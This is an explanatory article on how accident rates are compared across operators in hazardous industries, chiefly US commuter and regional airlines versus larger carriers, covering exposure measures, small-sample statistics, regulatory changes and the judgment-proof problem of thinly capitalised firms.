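# Firm size, experience and accident rates in aviation, chemical and nuclear industries

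## How accident rates are compared

Researchers who study accidents in hazardous industries compare operators of the same technology to find features associated with better or worse accident records. The operator is the airline, the owner of the chemical facility or the company that holds the nuclear plant's licence. Economists, engineers and regulators have done much of this work in the United States, where operators in all three industries must report their accidents to the federal government.

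Many of these comparisons bear on whether organisations that start running a dangerous technology are as safe as those already running it. If the newcomers are less safe, accidents rise faster than activity as they join, and a regulator has a reason to screen them or watch them closely. American aviation became a large test case after 1978, when Congress began to lift federal control over which airlines could fly where and at what price. *Aviation Deregulation and Safety in the United States* (Savage, 1999) reports that the number of airlines flying large jets rose from 60 in 1978 to 148 in 1985.

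### Small, new and lightly regulated

People who call small operators dangerous may mean small firms, small sites or small aircraft, and an operator can be small in one of these senses but large in another. An electricity company with a single reactor is a small nuclear operator running a very large plant. A multinational chemical company can own many small depots, and an airline with only a few aeroplanes can fly full-size jets.

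Which firms count as small also depends on the sample. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, sorted 35 US airlines into small, medium and large by yearly departures. She lacked the data to include commuter airlines, so even her small carriers were among the larger firms in the industry. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US aviation accidents, reports in *Safety and Industry Data Improvements for Part 135 Operations* (2024) that about 1,850 operators fly under the lighter federal rules for small commercial aircraft, and that some 550 of them have only one pilot or one authorised captain. Findings about Rose's small airlines do not carry over to these one-pilot and one-captain operators.

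Whether an airline is new is separate from how large it is. Savage's list of established jet carriers for 1991–95 includes Aloha, a small Hawaiian airline, as well as Delta and United. His new entrants, airlines that began scheduled interstate service after deregulation, flew jets under the same safety rules as all three. US aviation rules are stricter for larger aircraft, so a new airline with large jets faces stricter rules than an old one with nine-seaters.

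### Three industries and their measures

In aviation, researchers usually count accidents per million departures, or deaths per passenger or passenger mile. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates the safety of US airlines. Part 121 of its regulations sets stricter rules for larger airliners, and Part 135 sets lighter rules for small aircraft, including on-demand air taxis and many commuter airlines, which fly scheduled services. In March 1997, the FAA lowered the dividing line from 30 seats to 10. Part 121 now covers aeroplanes with more than nine passenger seats and cargo aircraft above a set payload, according to the NTSB's *US Civil Aviation Accident Statistics*.

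The main US source of data on chemical accidents is the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). A site that holds more than a threshold quantity of a listed chemical must file a Risk Management Plan (RMP) with the agency, and researchers call such a site an RMP facility. The plan includes a five-year accident history. Under EPA guidance, the history must include a release if it came from a process holding the chemical above its threshold and caused deaths, injuries or significant property damage on site, or known harm, evacuation or sheltering off site. The count therefore depends partly on a site's location, since a gas cloud that would force an evacuation near housing may harm nobody in a desert and so not need to be reported. Rates are usually given as accidents per facility-year, where a facility-year is one site for one year.

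The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects American reactors. Accidents that damage a reactor core are too rare to use for comparing operators, so researchers use initiating events, which are unplanned emergency shutdowns, or scrams. NRC's *Inspection Manual by Cornerstone* expresses them per 7,000 hours in which the reactor is critical (sustaining a chain reaction), which is about how long a typical plant runs in a year. Licensees report their figures each quarter, and NRC inspectors check them.

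### Accidents, incidents and exposure

An accident is an event involving death, serious injury or substantial damage, as the industry's regulator defines those terms. For aircraft, *§ 830.2 Definitions*, in the US federal regulations (eCFR), counts events from when the first person boards intending to fly until everyone has left. Serious injury includes any that requires more than 48 hours in hospital and any broken bone apart from simple fractures of fingers, toes or nose, so a passenger who breaks an ankle in turbulence has been in an aircraft accident. Substantial damage excludes dented skin, damaged wingtips and the failure of one engine, so an engine failure followed by a safe landing may be only an incident, a hazardous event that stops short of an accident.

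Differences in counting rules can change the totals a great deal. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, reported 394 deaths on board commercial aircraft in 2025. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) lists 67 for the same year. Only IATA counts turboprops, but most of the gap comes from one crash, Air India flight 171, in which 241 people on board died. Boeing left it out because the international group that classifies accidents still listed its cause as undetermined when Boeing published.

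An accident rate is the number of accidents divided by exposure, the amount of activity in which they could have happened. Savage explains that aviation analysts usually measure exposure in departures rather than miles or hours because most crashes occur during take-off or landing. The choice matters most when one group makes shorter trips than the other. In one year's figures from Flight Safety Foundation's *Absolute Zero*, commuter flights under Part 135 had 2.3 times the accident rate of Part 121 airline flights per departure, but about eight times the rate per hour flown. The rates imply that the average commuter flight lasted a little over half an hour and the average airline flight nearly two hours, so measuring by hours gives commuter flights much less exposure per departure.

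For small operators, the exposure figure is often an estimate, and sometimes a poor one. According to the NTSB, the FAA found in 2002 that it had underestimated the hours flown by non-scheduled Part 135 operators, and issued new figures for 1992 to 2000. Underestimating hours makes operators look more dangerous than they are. In its 2024 review of 576 Part 135 accidents from 2010 to 2022, the NTSB wanted to compare one-pilot operators with larger ones. The FAA had no estimate of flight hours by that category, so the NTSB could not calculate accident rates for the two groups. The NTSB's own database had no field for the category either, so staff had to read case files to identify the accidents involving one-pilot operators.

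### What a short record can show

Even a correct rate describes only what happened. The underlying risk is hidden, and when accidents are rare luck decides much of the record. Researchers deal with this through the Poisson distribution, which gives the probability of each possible number of events when there are many independent chances for a rare one. If λ is the accident rate per departure and D the number of departures, the expected number of accidents is

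μ = λ × D

and the probability of exactly k accidents is

P(k) = e^(−μ) × μ^k / k!

The probability of none at all is e^(−μ).

Rose used this model in her study of airline accidents. She modeled each airline's accident rate in a given year as λ = exp(Xβ), where X is a set of traits such as average flight length, experience and profit margin, and β is the set of weights she estimated. The exponential form keeps the rate from falling below zero. In a Poisson distribution, the variance of the counts equals their mean. If accidents came in clusters, or if airlines differed in ways not included in the model, the variance would exceed the mean. Rose tested for this excess variance and did not find it.

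Savage's figures show that little can be concluded from a small group's record under the model. His new entrants together made about 145,000 departures a year, or 725,000 in five years. Part 121 carriers as a whole had 0.34 fatal accidents per million departures. At that rate, the expected number of fatal accidents among the new entrants in five years would be 0.25. At triple the rate, it would be 0.74, and the probability of having none would still be about 48%.

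| | At 0.34 per million departures | At triple that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Expected fatal accidents in 5 years | 0.25 | 0.74 |
| Probability of none in 5 years | 78% | 48% |
| Expected fatal accidents in 20 years | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Probability of none in 20 years | 37% | 5% |

Five years without a fatal accident is therefore weak evidence of safety, because a group with ordinary risk is only about 1.6 times as likely to have such a record as a group with triple the risk. A single fatal accident is not much more informative. It would put the entrants' observed rate at 1.4 per million departures, four times the norm, but a group with ordinary risk has a 22% chance of at least one in five years. The entrants' observed rate cannot fall between zero and four times the norm. The established carriers in Savage's table flew 5.8 million departures a year and would expect about ten fatal accidents in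 five years, enough to estimate their rate fairly well.

Extending the comparison to twenty years has limited benefit, and few new airlines last that long. Over twenty years at the same volume, a group with ordinary risk would have three or more fatal accidents about 8% of the time. An analyst who required at least four accidents as firmer evidence would detect a tripled risk only about a third of the time.

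A single airline's accident rate can depend heavily on one or two accidents. Rose (1991), in *Fear of Flying?*, plotted the accident rates of major US airlines for 1981–85 but left out World Airlines, which had two accidents and a rate of more than 51 per million departures. The next highest rate was 12.5. World's rate implies that it made only about 39,000 departures in those five years. With one accident its rate would have been about 26, and with none, zero. An airline of that size with average risk would rarely have two accidents by chance, but World stands out because it had the highest rate of 35 airlines, and that figure is no guide to its rate over the next five years. Studies that class World as a new entrant include this outlier in the group's average, although the airline had flown charters before deregulation.

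Accident rates also swing widely when exposure is small. Turboprops operated by airlines from the Commonwealth of Independent States had no accidents in 2024 and four in 2025, so their rate in IATA's tables rose from zero to almost 65 per million flights. Boeing flags the rates of aircraft types with fewer than a million departures, and Savage's new entrants had fewer than that combined. Airbus' *Traffic and Accidents in 2025* uses ten-year averages even for the world's jets as a whole, because a single year may mislead.

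### Why nobody can rank the airlines

In the 1990s the FAA considered whether to give travellers more safety data on individual airlines. Its study, *Aviation Safety Data Accessibility Study Index*, concluded that accident records gave no basis for ranking US carriers. It listed eight major airlines by a passenger's risk of death in three overlapping decades between 1974 and 1993. A different airline had the lowest risk in each period, and each of those airlines was in the bottom half in the other two periods. One airline had no passenger deaths in 1974–83 but came seventh of eight in the next two lists.

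The study explains the result with a die. A fair die rolled six times will sometimes show the same face four or more times, and one airline could likewise suffer four of six crashes by chance. The study puts the chance of such a run at around 10%. The exact figure is about 5%, so the run is less common than the study implies, but it still doesn't prove that the airline is unsafe. Arnold Barnett and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion in *Airline Safety* (1979). They found that the fatal accident records of 18 US domestic airlines differed by less than would be expected from chance alone, but that there were large and statistically significant differences among 40 international flag carriers.

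Differences in accident rates are easier to detect between groups of firms than between single firms, because pooling increases exposure. According to the FAA study, major US jet airlines have lower accident rates than regional and commuter carriers, and airlines from developed countries have lower rates than those from poorer ones. Its conclusions about new entrants are more tentative, because experts disagreed over which carriers belonged in the group and which events to count. But a pooled average for "small airlines" or "new airlines" may not describe any firm in the group.

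### Counting lesser events

The other way to get more data is to count milder events. Counting all accidents instead of only fatal ones helps. Savage's Part 121 carriers had 2.98 accidents per million departures, so his new entrants would be expected to have about two accidents in five years at the ordinary rate and between six and seven at triple the rate. Counting incidents adds far more data. In Rose's sample, airlines had about 3 accidents per million departures in 1980–86 and 87 reported incidents per million in 1981–86.

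Incidents outnumber accidents, but incident counts are less reliable. A crash is hard to hide, whereas an incident is counted only if someone decides that a hazard qualifies and reports it. Rose points out that safety-conscious airlines may report a larger share of their incidents, which would make them look less safe. In her own results, international flights had only 1–5% of the incidents she would have expected from comparable domestic flights, while their accident rate was about 35% higher. She thinks under-reporting probably explains at least part of the shortfall in incidents, because the FAA is likely to know less about events outside US airspace, but she could not tell how much of it reflects a real difference. Reporting also changes over time. Reported near-collisions appeared to rise in the mid-1980s after air traffic control adopted software that automatically logged breaches of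 aircraft spacing.

The *Aviation Safety Data Accessibility Study Index* warns that an airline that reports incidents diligently could look accident-prone once the figures are public, and would then have a reason to report less. A small operator without a safety department may also report few incidents because nobody there has the job of reporting them. This would make small firms look safer than they are, so a higher reported incident rate at small firms than at large ones is more convincing than a lower one.

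It is also doubtful whether lesser events predict deadly ones. The FAA study reproduces correlations that Barnett calculated for major US airlines between 1990 and early 1996. Airlines with more incidents had, if anything, a slightly lower passenger death risk (a correlation of −0.10), and the correlation was more negative when he counted only serious accidents (−0.34). With so few airlines and fatal crashes, these numbers are mostly noise, and the study advises against taking them literally. They are still a reason not to assume that the airline with the most incidents is the one most likely to have passenger deaths. Emergency shutdowns of reactors can be counted more reliably than pilots' near misses because they are harder to conceal, but using them to predict severe accidents is just as much an inference.

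### Routes, equipment and the quantity of hazard

Even when accident counts are large and accurately reported, small operators' size may not be the cause of their higher accident rate. Confounding occurs when two groups also differ in another way that affects accidents, and analysts attribute the effect of that difference to the one they are studying.

Routes may explain some of the difference in accident rates between small and large airlines. In Rose's study, Alaskan carriers had roughly three and a half times the accident rate of comparable airlines elsewhere, which she attributes to climate and operating conditions. The NTSB similarly notes that small aircraft carry patients at night and in bad weather, and serve remote places without weather reporting or good communications. A large airline that took over those flights would face much of the same risk.

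Accident rates also depend on the aircraft. IATA counted 3.70 accidents per million turboprop flights worldwide over 2021–25 and 0.98 per million jet flights. Airbus' *Fatal Accidents* reports that the newest generation of jets had about a third of the previous generation's fatal accident rate in 2025. An airline that can afford only older or smaller aircraft will have a worse record than others even if its pilots and mechanics are equally good. IATA's members had 0.72 accidents per million flights in 2025, against 3.09 for other airlines. The association's safety audit may explain part of the difference, but a raw comparison cannot separate the audit's effect from the effects of the aircraft and airports used by the airlines that pass it.

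The quantity of hazardous material on site confounds comparisons between chemical plants. Rates per facility-year count a site with one tank and a complex with dozens of processes as equal exposure. Small sites report fewer accidents per site than large ones, but they also hold less material that could escape. Whether to adjust for this depends on the question. The unadjusted rate is appropriate for deciding whether to permit another small site, because the new site would also hold a small stock. Judging whether small firms manage hazards well requires comparing sites that hold similar amounts.

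A partial remedy is to compare an operator with itself over time. In some of her models, Rose allowed each airline its own average accident rate and studied departures from it. This removes the effects of an airline's permanent features, such as a base in Alaska. It also removes the effect of a firm's size class, which does not change in her data. The method is therefore much better suited to studying finances or experience, which vary from year to year, than size.

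Supervision can also bias the comparison in the opposite direction. According to the FAA study, if inspectors step in whenever an airline looks weak, the weakness may never show up as accidents. An equal accident record would then be partly the result of inspections, and would not justify relaxing them.

Commuter airlines had much higher accident rates than jet airlines for years. Rose noted that this could mean they spent less on safety, flew less reliable aircraft or used airports without modern navigation aids. What regulators should do depends on which explanation is right, because stricter rules on safety practices would help in the first case but do little in the other two.

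## Commuter airlines and safety rules

In the early 1980s, the gap in accident rates between commuter and jet airlines worried the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO's *Small Air Carrier Aircraft Safety* (1983), testimony to a House subcommittee, put the commuter accident rate per flight hour at over seven times that of large scheduled airlines, and the air taxi rate at over 18 times.

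GAO's fuller study, *Safety Standards On Small Passenger Aircraft* (1984), gives the yearly figures, the lowest of which is seven.

| Accidents per 100,000 flight hours | Large scheduled airlines | Commuters | Air taxis | Commuter rate as a multiple of large-airline rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 0.36 | 3.83 | 4.78 | 10.6 |
| 1978 | 0.35 | 4.68 | 5.58 | 13.4 |
| 1979 | 0.36 | 4.44 | 4.34 | 12.4 |
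| 1980 | 0.22 | 3.23 | 4.70 | 14.6 |
| 1981 | 0.38 | 2.66 | 5.35 | 7.0 |
| 1982 | 0.23 | 1.72 | 5.09 | 7.4 |

The commuter rate fell by almost two-thirds between 1978 and 1982, while the air taxi rate hardly moved.

Small aircraft accounted for most of the commuters' accidents. GAO calculated that commuter passenger flights in 1980–82 had 2.00 accidents per 100,000 hours in aircraft with up to nine seats, 0.87 in those with 10 to 19, 0.56 in those with 20 to 30, and 0.14 in larger aircraft. The last two rates are based on three accidents and one accident, respectively, so only the difference between the two smallest classes is even somewhat reliable.

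These rates also depend on a disputed estimate of flight hours. GAO took its hours by aircraft size from the commuter airlines' trade association, whose total for the three years was 6.1 million. The NTSB's commuter rates for the same years imply about 3.6 million. Based on the association's hours, commuter passenger flights had about four times the accident rate of large airlines, but the NTSB's figures give a ratio of nine. The NTSB included cargo flights, which explains part of the difference, but most of it comes from the different estimates of flight hours.

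### Take-offs and the largest commuters

Accident rates per hour also make short flights look more dangerous than rates per take-off do. GAO estimated that small commuter aircraft made about twice as many take-offs per hour as large airliners. Halving the 1982 ratio of commuter to large-airline accident rates per hour gives a commuter rate per take-off a little under four times that of the large airlines.

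Oster and Zorn (1987), in *Deregulation's Impact On Airline Safety*, measured risk as passenger deaths per million boardings on domestic scheduled flights outside Alaska and Hawaii. Their baseline was the trunk airlines, the large carriers descended from those the government licensed in 1938. Between 1979 and 1985, the trunks had 0.38 deaths per million boardings and the commuters had 1.27, or 3.3 times as many.

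That average covered very different firms. The 20 largest commuters had a rate of 0.67, less than twice that of the trunks. Oster and Zorn examined 60 small-city markets that had lost jet service, and in 55 of them the replacement was one of these 20 or another large commuter allied with a jet airline. The record of the largest commuters was therefore the relevant one for passengers in those cities.

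The replacement flights also made fewer stops on the way to the hub airport. The old jet services averaged 0.59 intermediate stops, so a trip involved 1.59 take-offs, against 1.30 on the commuters. Rose multiplied each death rate by the number of take-offs to get the risk per trip:

0.38 × 1.59 = 0.60 deaths per million trips by jet

0.67 × 1.30 = 0.87 deaths per million trips on a large commuter

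| 1979–85 | Trunk airlines | Commuters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths per million boardings, all commuters | 0.38 | 1.27 | 3.3 |
| Deaths per million boardings, 20 largest commuters | 0.38 | 0.67 | 1.8 |
| Deaths per million trips, 20 largest commuters | 0.60 | 0.87 | 1.4 |

The last step, multiplying by 1.59, probably overcorrects slightly because it counts some of the danger from extra take-offs twice. A passenger who stays aboard during a stop counts as one boarding, so the rate of 0.38 already includes the danger of some extra take-offs, which were more common on jet flights than on commuter flights.

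The comparison also depends on which jet airlines are used. Before deregulation, most of the 60 markets had been served by local service airlines, which the government had licensed to connect small cities. Oster and Zorn compared the largest commuters with these airlines' 1970–78 record of 0.65 deaths per million boardings and found the two rates about equal. But the local service airlines' rate fell to 0.01 in 1979–85, and a comparison over those same years would make the largest commuters look dozens of times more dangerous. A change that large within one small group of airlines mostly reflects how few fatal crashes there were.

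Comparing only the 20 largest commuter airlines shows how deregulation affected passengers in small cities, but it reveals little about small operators because it excludes them. Commuter airlines ranked 21st to 50th by passengers had 1.21 deaths per million boardings in 1979–85, and those below the top 50 had 4.08, almost 11 times the trunk airlines' rate. Oster and Zorn estimated that driving to the same hub would have caused between 1.9 and 2.3 deaths per million trips. Travellers who switched from driving to one of the larger commuter airlines were therefore safer, but those who switched to a very small one probably were not.

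### One gap on four measures

The difference had narrowed by the mid-1990s. Savage compared flights under Part 121 with scheduled flights under Part 135, which then covered aircraft with up to 30 seats. His accident and death counts are averages for 1992–96, and his exposure figures are for 1995.

| 1992–96 | Part 121 | Part 135 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents per million departures | 2.98 | 4.41 | 1.5 |
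| Fatal accidents per million departures | 0.34 | 1.06 | 3.1 |
| Passenger deaths per million boardings | 0.26 | 0.38 | 1.5 |
| Passenger deaths per billion passenger miles | 0.27 | 1.56 | 5.8 |

Savage writes that fatal accidents were 150% more frequent under Part 135, but the rates in his table give a figure of about 210%. The table is right, because the Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *U.S. Commuter Air Carrier Safety Data* list 17 fatal accidents in the five years, or 1.06 per million departures by Savage's method.

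The ratio per mile is the highest because the average journey was 990 miles under Part 121 and 240 under Part 135.

Commuters had three times the rate of fatal accidents but only one and a half times the deaths per boarding, because their average fatal accident killed fewer people relative to the average passenger load. This ratio, calculated by dividing deaths per boarding by fatal accidents per departure, was about one-third for Part 135 and about three-quarters for Part 121. Five Part 121 crashes between 1994 and 1996 killed everyone or almost everyone on board, and the commuter count includes accidents on scheduled cargo flights, which carried no passengers.

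After allowing for the extra stops on jet flights, Savage concluded that Part 135 was about 20% riskier per boarding. That estimate depends heavily on the years he chose. For 1990–96, his adjusted rates are 0.62 deaths per million boardings under Part 135 and 0.27 under Part 121, a ratio of 2.3. The longer period includes 1991, when 77 people died in commuter accidents, more than in the next three years combined. One bad year is enough to raise the gap from 20% to 130%, so neither figure is strong evidence on its own. It is clearer that the gap narrowed over time, since the same calculation for 1980–84 gives a ratio of nearly seven.

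By then, many of the larger commuters had also moved to Part 121 as they bought bigger aircraft, and Savage counts them in that group. His Part 135 group is therefore closer to a sample of small-aircraft operators than Oster and Zorn's, which included airlines flying propeller aircraft with up to 60 seats under either set of rules.

### New rules and new aircraft

In 1978 the FAA tightened its rules for commuter airlines, and over the following years the airlines replaced small piston-engined aircraft with larger turboprops, which use gas turbines to drive their propellers. Either change could have made the airlines safer.

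The 1978 rules brought commuter pilots' qualifications close to those at jet airlines, required more thorough maintenance and strengthened training. Oster and Zorn credit the rules with much of the fall in deaths that followed. Commuters had 2.65 passenger deaths per million boardings in 1970–78 and 1.27 in 1979–85. The rate for the 20 largest hardly changed, from 0.69 to 0.67, and Oster and Zorn think this is because most of them already did what the FAA now required. The rate fell from 3.27 to 1.21 for the next 30 and from 13.32 to 4.08 for the remaining small carriers.

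They also sorted the deaths by the main factor behind each accident. Deaths per million boardings fell from 1.07 to 0.35 for equipment failure, from 0.46 to 0.05 for pilot error, and from 0.61 to 0.27 for weather. These three declines account for the whole improvement, and they are in the kinds of accident that better maintenance and training should prevent.

Savage attributes more of the improvement to changes in the aircraft. In 1978 about three-quarters of the commuter fleet had piston engines, and aircraft with fewer than 20 seats flew 80% of passenger miles. By 1994 turboprops made up 72% of the fleet, and aircraft with 20 or more seats flew about 80% of passenger miles. Piston engines have more moving parts and need more maintenance, so replacing them should also have cut deaths from equipment failure. At GAO's accident rates for 1980–82, an airline that replaced all its nine-seaters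 with aircraft with 20 to 30 seats could have expected about 70% fewer accidents per hour.

The 1978 rule changes may not explain all of the improvement. Many of them did not apply to aircraft with nine or fewer seats, and GAO found that the operating rules for those aircraft still closely resembled the old ones. The smallest commuters were the most likely to fly such aircraft. If the new rules had caused most of the improvement, these carriers should have improved less than the middle group, which had more aircraft under the new requirements. Their death rate fell by 69%, compared with 63% for the middle group.

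The timing of the decline gives each explanation some support. The accident rate per hour fell steeply in the four years after 1978, roughly as one would expect from new rules, though the fleet was also changing in those years. The decline continued for another decade and a half. The Bureau of Transportation Statistics reports 2.14 commuter accidents per 100,000 departures in 1980, 0.70 in 1985 and 0.31 in 1996. A single rule change would not normally keep lowering the rate for 18 years, but the gradual replacement of aircraft could. Most plausibly, the rules helped early on, especially at mid-sized carriers, and larger turboprops brought most of the later gains.

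The two causes also overlap, because the FAA set its design standards by aircraft size, so a commuter airline that bought a bigger aircraft also got one that had met a higher standard. A twin-engined airliner with 20 or more seats had to be able to lose an engine on take-off and still clear obstacles, a requirement that did not apply to one with nine seats. GAO traced 27 of 123 commuter accidents in 1979–81 to engine failure, and 23 of the 27 involved aircraft with nine or fewer seats.

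Most of the smallest aircraft had been designed for private owners. An owner flying for pleasure might put 100 hours a year on an aircraft that a commuter airline would fly for 1,000, with many more landings. Yet the FAA set fatigue limits only for the wings. Aircraft with nine or fewer seats could also fly on instruments with one pilot if they had a working autopilot. An NTSB survey in 1980 found that 70% of commuter operators had permission to do this, and many of them said it was only marginally safe in many areas.

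Some weaknesses came from the firms' small size. NTSB investigators reported that small carriers often had no simulator, no full-time instructors and no aircraft to spare for training. Oster and Zorn suggest that a larger airline can afford specialist mechanics and a bigger stock of parts. In their data for 1979–85, equipment failure caused 0.11 deaths per million boardings at the 20 largest commuters, 0.52 at the next 30 and 1.15 at the rest. The smallest carriers also flew the most piston aircraft under the weakest rules, so these figures don't isolate the effect of firm size.

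Safety rules also could do little about where commuter airlines flew. The trade association expected that by 1986 about 99% of airports served only by large airlines would have full instrument landing systems, compared with 63% of those served only by commuter airlines. Commuter flights spent more of their time at low altitude, in the weather that jets climb above.

GAO asked why the FAA had left the rules for the smallest aircraft so lenient. Officials and operators replied that these aircraft carried only 1–2% of paying passengers and that full airline standards would ruin the firms that flew them. GAO pointed out that 1–2% was still over two million people a year, and that the FAA had never compared the costs of stricter standards with their benefits.

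### The same rules for most commuters

From the late 1960s Allegheny Airlines, a local service carrier, handed over thinly used routes to independent commuter airlines that flew under its name. These Allegheny Commuter partners had a safety record comparable with that of jet carriers even before the law required them to meet the same standards. Small airlines could evidently be safe when a large airline's reputation was also at stake, but Allegheny may simply have picked good partners. Rose expected supervision by a major airline to have a similar effect on the commuters that later sold seats under a major's flight code, but in 1991 she knew of no study that had tested this.

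In March 1997, the FAA lowered the threshold for Part 121, the rules that jet airlines follow, from 30 seats to 10. This brought most of the remaining commuter airlines under those rules, and Savage expected Part 121 to cover over 98% of commuter flying as a result. He had some reason to be optimistic about safety, because in his figures commuters already under Part 121 had a lower rate of accidents and incidents than the established jet airlines.

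The official statistics cannot show whether the change worked, because the larger and safer aircraft moved from the commuter series to the Part 121 statistics and only the nine-seaters remained. Flight hours in the commuter series fell from 2.76 million in 1996 to 0.35 million in 1998. The accident rate per departure more than tripled because the mix of aircraft changed, not because commuter flying became more dangerous.

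The crashes of the next decade provide a better test. By then the larger commuters were called regional airlines and operated more than half of scheduled domestic flights, many of them sold under a major carrier's name. According to Frontline's *How Safe Are Regionals?*, a string of fatal accidents from 2003 to 2009 all involved regional airlines. If regionals flew half the flights and were as safe as the majors, four such accidents in a row would all involve regionals about one time in 16, so the string is some evidence, though not conclusive, that they were less safe.

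The last of these accidents was the crash of Continental Connection flight 3407 near Buffalo in February 2009. Colgan Air, a regional airline, was flying the Bombardier Q400 turboprop for Continental. The captain responded wrongly to a stall warning, the aircraft stalled, and all 49 people on board and one person on the ground died. Colgan operated under Part 121, so it had the same legal obligations as Continental.

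Colgan's practices could still differ, because the rules set only a minimum. Frontline reported that many major airlines voluntarily exceeded FAA standards while some regionals did not, and that some majors left oversight of their partners to the FAA. In one voluntary programme, airlines collected data from routine flights to spot dangerous habits before they caused an accident. Colgan joined only after the crash. Its arrangement with Continental resembled Allegheny's with its commuters on paper, but sharing a name makes passengers safer only if the larger airline checks what its partner does.

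Congress responded in 2010 by ordering higher qualifications for airline pilots. Since 2013 co-pilots under Part 121 have needed an airline transport pilot certificate, which normally requires 1,500 hours of flying, though military pilots and some graduates need fewer. Previously they needed only a commercial licence, which required about 250 hours. Both Colgan pilots had more than 1,500 hours when they crashed, so the rule would not have grounded either of them, although the captain had far fewer when Colgan hired him.

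After Colgan, nearly 16 years passed before another US passenger airline had a crash that killed more than one person. Regional and major airlines shared in that record, which fits the idea that equal rules had produced similar safety. The record doesn't show that the 1,500-hour requirement was responsible, because the FAA also introduced new rules on fatigue and stall training in those years, and more airlines began monitoring their flight data. Flight Safety Foundation's *2025 Safety Report* (2026) opens with the accident that ended this period, the midair collision near Washington's Reagan National Airport on 29 January 2025. The airliner was a regional jet, but its collision with an Army helicopter in crowded airspace is weak evidence about the airline's own standards.

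### Part 135 today

The commuter airlines still under Part 135 continue to have a higher accident rate than scheduled airlines under Part 121. In 2010, they had 1.026 accidents per 100,000 departures, 3.7 times the Part 121 rate of 0.276, according to NTSB data reported in *Nothing Doing* (Darby, 2011). The commuter rate had almost tripled since 2009, but only because the number of accidents rose from two to six.

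No one died in a commuter accident from 2007 to 2010. Commuter airlines made about 2.3 million departures in those four years. They would have had about an 8% chance of no fatal accidents at the Part 135 fatal accident rate in Savage's table, and about a 45% chance at the Part 121 rate. The record is therefore only moderate evidence that commuter airlines had become safer.

On-demand flying is harder to compare because the FAA has no count of on-demand departures. The fatal accident rate for on-demand flying in 2010 was 0.20 per 100,000 flight hours, half the average for 2001–09. Annual deaths ranged from 12 to 41 between 2010 and 2014 in the Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *U.S. On-Demand Air Taxi Safety Data*, compared with 105 in 1980.

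The NTSB found that accident rates remained higher under Part 135 than under Part 121 from 2010 to 2022. It counted 116 fatal accidents under Part 135 in that period. The National Safety Council's *Airplane Crashes* records no deaths on board scheduled major airline flights in 2024, and so a fatal accident rate of zero.

The NTSB would like passengers to have the same level of safety across commercial aviation, but accepts that some Part 135 operators fly in harder conditions. It looked for accidents that better procedures might have prevented. Twelve of these, with 45 deaths, involved poor control or tracking of flights. The NTSB wants all operators except those with only one pilot or one captain to employ certificated dispatchers, who share responsibility with the captain for deciding whether a flight should go. Another five accidents, with 11 deaths, involved the loading of single-engined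 aircraft.

In February 2025, seven months after the NTSB published that review, a scheduled Bering Air flight to Nome, Alaska, crashed on sea ice, killing all 10 people on board. The NTSB found that the pilot had let the airspeed fall too low, probably while managing the ice protection system, and that the aircraft was too heavy for icy conditions (*Probe cites history of overweight flights, inadequate oversight in deadly crash*, Associated Press via ABC News, 2026). Investigators also found a pattern of overweight flights and understated weights in the airline's loading records.

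The NTSB blamed the FAA's supervision as well. Bering Air had grown quickly after the pandemic and the bankruptcy of its largest competitor, but the FAA had not increased its scrutiny in response. The FAA also missed the airline's routine overweight flights. Weight limits already applied to Bering Air, so a stricter limit would have made little difference unless someone had checked the loading.

The FAA's main recent change to Part 135, made in April 2024, requires all operators to adopt a safety management system, a formal process for finding hazards, deciding what to do about them and checking that the remedy works. Part 121 airlines have needed one since 2018, and the NTSB asked the FAA in 2016 to extend the requirement to Part 135. The NTSB has also asked the FAA to make Part 135 operators monitor their flight data, which Colgan had not done, and repeated that request after the Bering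 Air crash.

Operators have until 28 May 2027 to comply with the rule. Business Jet Traveler's *The Safety Question Worth Asking Before Your Next Charter* (2026) reported in September that most had not yet said they would. The FAA has excused operators with only one pilot or one authorised captain from the parts of the rule it considers impractical for them.

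## Financial pressure and limited liability

Safety rules set a minimum, but each operator decides how far to exceed it. Training, spare parts and newer aircraft cost money now, and they reduce the risk of an accident that might never have happened anyway. A firm that needs to save money can therefore cut safety spending for some time without visible harm.

Some firms cut safety spending because they are short of cash. An airline may expect a simulator to pay for itself within ten years and still not buy one, because its earnings are low and banks will not lend to it. Rose suggests that the largest airlines may have deeper reserves and better access to outside finance.

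Firms close to bankruptcy may also have a reason to gamble on safety. Suppose an airline will fail this year unless it saves $1 million, and postponing maintenance would save that much but create a 1% chance of a fatal crash. Postponing the work gives the owners a 99% chance of keeping a firm they would otherwise lose, and if there is a crash, the victims and creditors bear most of the extra loss. Savage cites theoretical work by Devra Golbe, and by Jeremy Bulow and John Shoven, showing that firms near bankruptcy may choose low safety for this reason. Golbe found that theory gives no clear prediction for firms that are in decline but not near bankruptcy.

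American pilots reported this kind of pressure after deregulation. In a 1986 survey by their union, the Air Line Pilots Association, 10% said they were frequently pressured to fly with more equipment out of order than the rules for their aircraft allowed, and another 40% said they sometimes were. Leon Moses and Savage found that pilots at airlines that had lost money in 1980–85 were more likely to say that deregulation had harmed safety. Savage accepts that the union was a biased source. A bias shared by all its members would not explain the difference between profitable and unprofitable airlines, but pilots at struggling firms may have had more grievances of every kind.

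### Firms worth less than the harm they could cause

A firm with plenty of cash may still spend too little on safety if an accident could cost more than the firm is worth. A court can order the firm to pay for all the harm, but it can pay only what it has, and limited liability protects its shareholders' other property. Economists call such a firm judgment-proof. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, worked out how it would behave.

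Let x be the cost of the care a firm takes, p(x) the probability of an accident, H the harm an accident would cause and A the firm's assets. More care makes an accident less likely. The best level of care for society is the one that minimises

x + p(x) × H

A firm that is liable for any harm it causes, and that cares only about its average result, instead minimises

x + p(x) × min(H, A)

where min(H, A) is the smaller of the harm and the firm's assets. If the firm could pay for all the harm, the two formulas are the same. If it could not, it stops spending on care too early, because part of the benefit of each extra dollar goes to victims whom it could never have compensated. In Shavell's model, care rises with assets, and a firm with few enough assets takes no care at all.

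Suppose an accident would cause $1 billion of harm and has a 1% chance of happening each year. Spending $1 million a year on precautions would halve that chance. The expected saving to society is 0.5% of $1 billion, or $5 million a year, five times the cost. A firm worth $10 million can lose no more than that in an accident, so it saves only 0.5% of $10 million, or $50,000 a year, and loses money by taking the precautions.

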